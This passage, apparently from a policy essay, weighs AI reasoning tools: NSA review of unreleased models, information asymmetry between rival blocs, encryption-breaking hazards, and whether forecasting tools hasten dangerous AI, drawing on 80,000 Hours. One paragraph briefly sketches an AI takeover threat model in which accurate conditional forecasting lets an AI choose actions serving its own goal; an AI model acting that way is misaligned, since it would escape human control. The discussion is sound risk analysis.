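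The NSA's role in AI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such an advantage. According to VandeHei, the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. Seeing every important code-breaking discovery first would help the NSA protect American networks. It could also let the agency read other people's messages for longer, if it delayed telling them about a weakness. In December it instead pressed for faster repairs, even though these will make some of its own spying harder. But the public learned of the problem months after the government did, and could not find out about a weakness that the NSA chose to keep secret.

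Knowledge can also be uneven when each group is well informed about itself but not about the others. Two blocs of countries might use AI to settle their internal disputes and plan better, and so become more formidable enemies. The models of racing suggest this is especially dangerous if each bloc knows its own strength but not the other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this is never safer than when neither knows even its own strength. In the fourth row of the earlier table, the risk is zero when neither side knows either's strength, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. In that case, blocs that already know their own strength would reduce the risk by revealing it to each other. In the first row, revealing it would increase the risk further.

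Sharing a tool widely is the wrong way to deal with an information hazard, because a tool that finds weaknesses in encryption, for example, becomes more dangerous with each careless or hostile person who has it. The best policy therefore depends on what the tool does. Giving everyone a good fact-checker or accurate forecasts would reduce the advantage of those in power and be of little use to attackers. Tools that break encryption need tighter control, with enough outside supervision to stop the people in control from abusing them.

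### Reasoning tools that speed up AI

Tools for better reasoning might bring dangerous AI sooner. They could attract money and talent to AI in general. They could also improve the abilities that would make an AI takeover possible, since planning requires predicting the consequences of actions. The conditional forecasts that governments most need are especially close to planning, because an AI that can accurately predict the result of each of a thousand possible actions only has to pick the one that best serves its goal.

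80,000 Hours answers that any extra excitement about AI would matter little next to the billions of dollars that companies already spend on it, while a small field can have an outsized effect on how wisely people decide. Developers can also choose safer projects, such as fact-checking, which seems much less risky than strategic planning or persuasion. And if the tools greatly improve people's decisions, they may be worthwhile even if they bring dangerous abilities somewhat sooner.

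The answer about money is convincing on excitement but less so on ideas, because a small team could find a better way to train AI on long-term forecasting and every large company could copy it within months. Choosing safer projects, such as fact-checkers, would reduce this risk but give up some of the benefits. A fact-checker could not have told officials in June 2026 what would happen if they restricted Anthropic's models.

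Whether the benefits of better tools outweigh the lost preparation time depends on how much each month of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the tools would cut that risk from 10% to 9% but bring dangerous AI forward by a month. They would be worth building unless an extra month of preparation would reduce the risk by more than one percentage point. If they brought dangerous AI forward by a year, they would be worth building only if each month of preparation reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 points. Nobody has good estimates of how much a month of preparation would help or how far the tools would bring dangerous AI forward, though a month seems more plausible than a year for a field with so few people in it.

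80,000 Hours adds that people can both build these tools and support slowing down dangerous AI. Unlike slowing down, building a tool doesn't need the agreement of companies or officials, so anyone can start. That makes progress easier, but it also makes it hard to stop a team that has misjudged the risk of its own project. Partly because of such risks, 80,000 Hours suggests that a few hundred particularly thoughtful people enter the field for now, and that those deciding what to build get help judging how others might misuse it.
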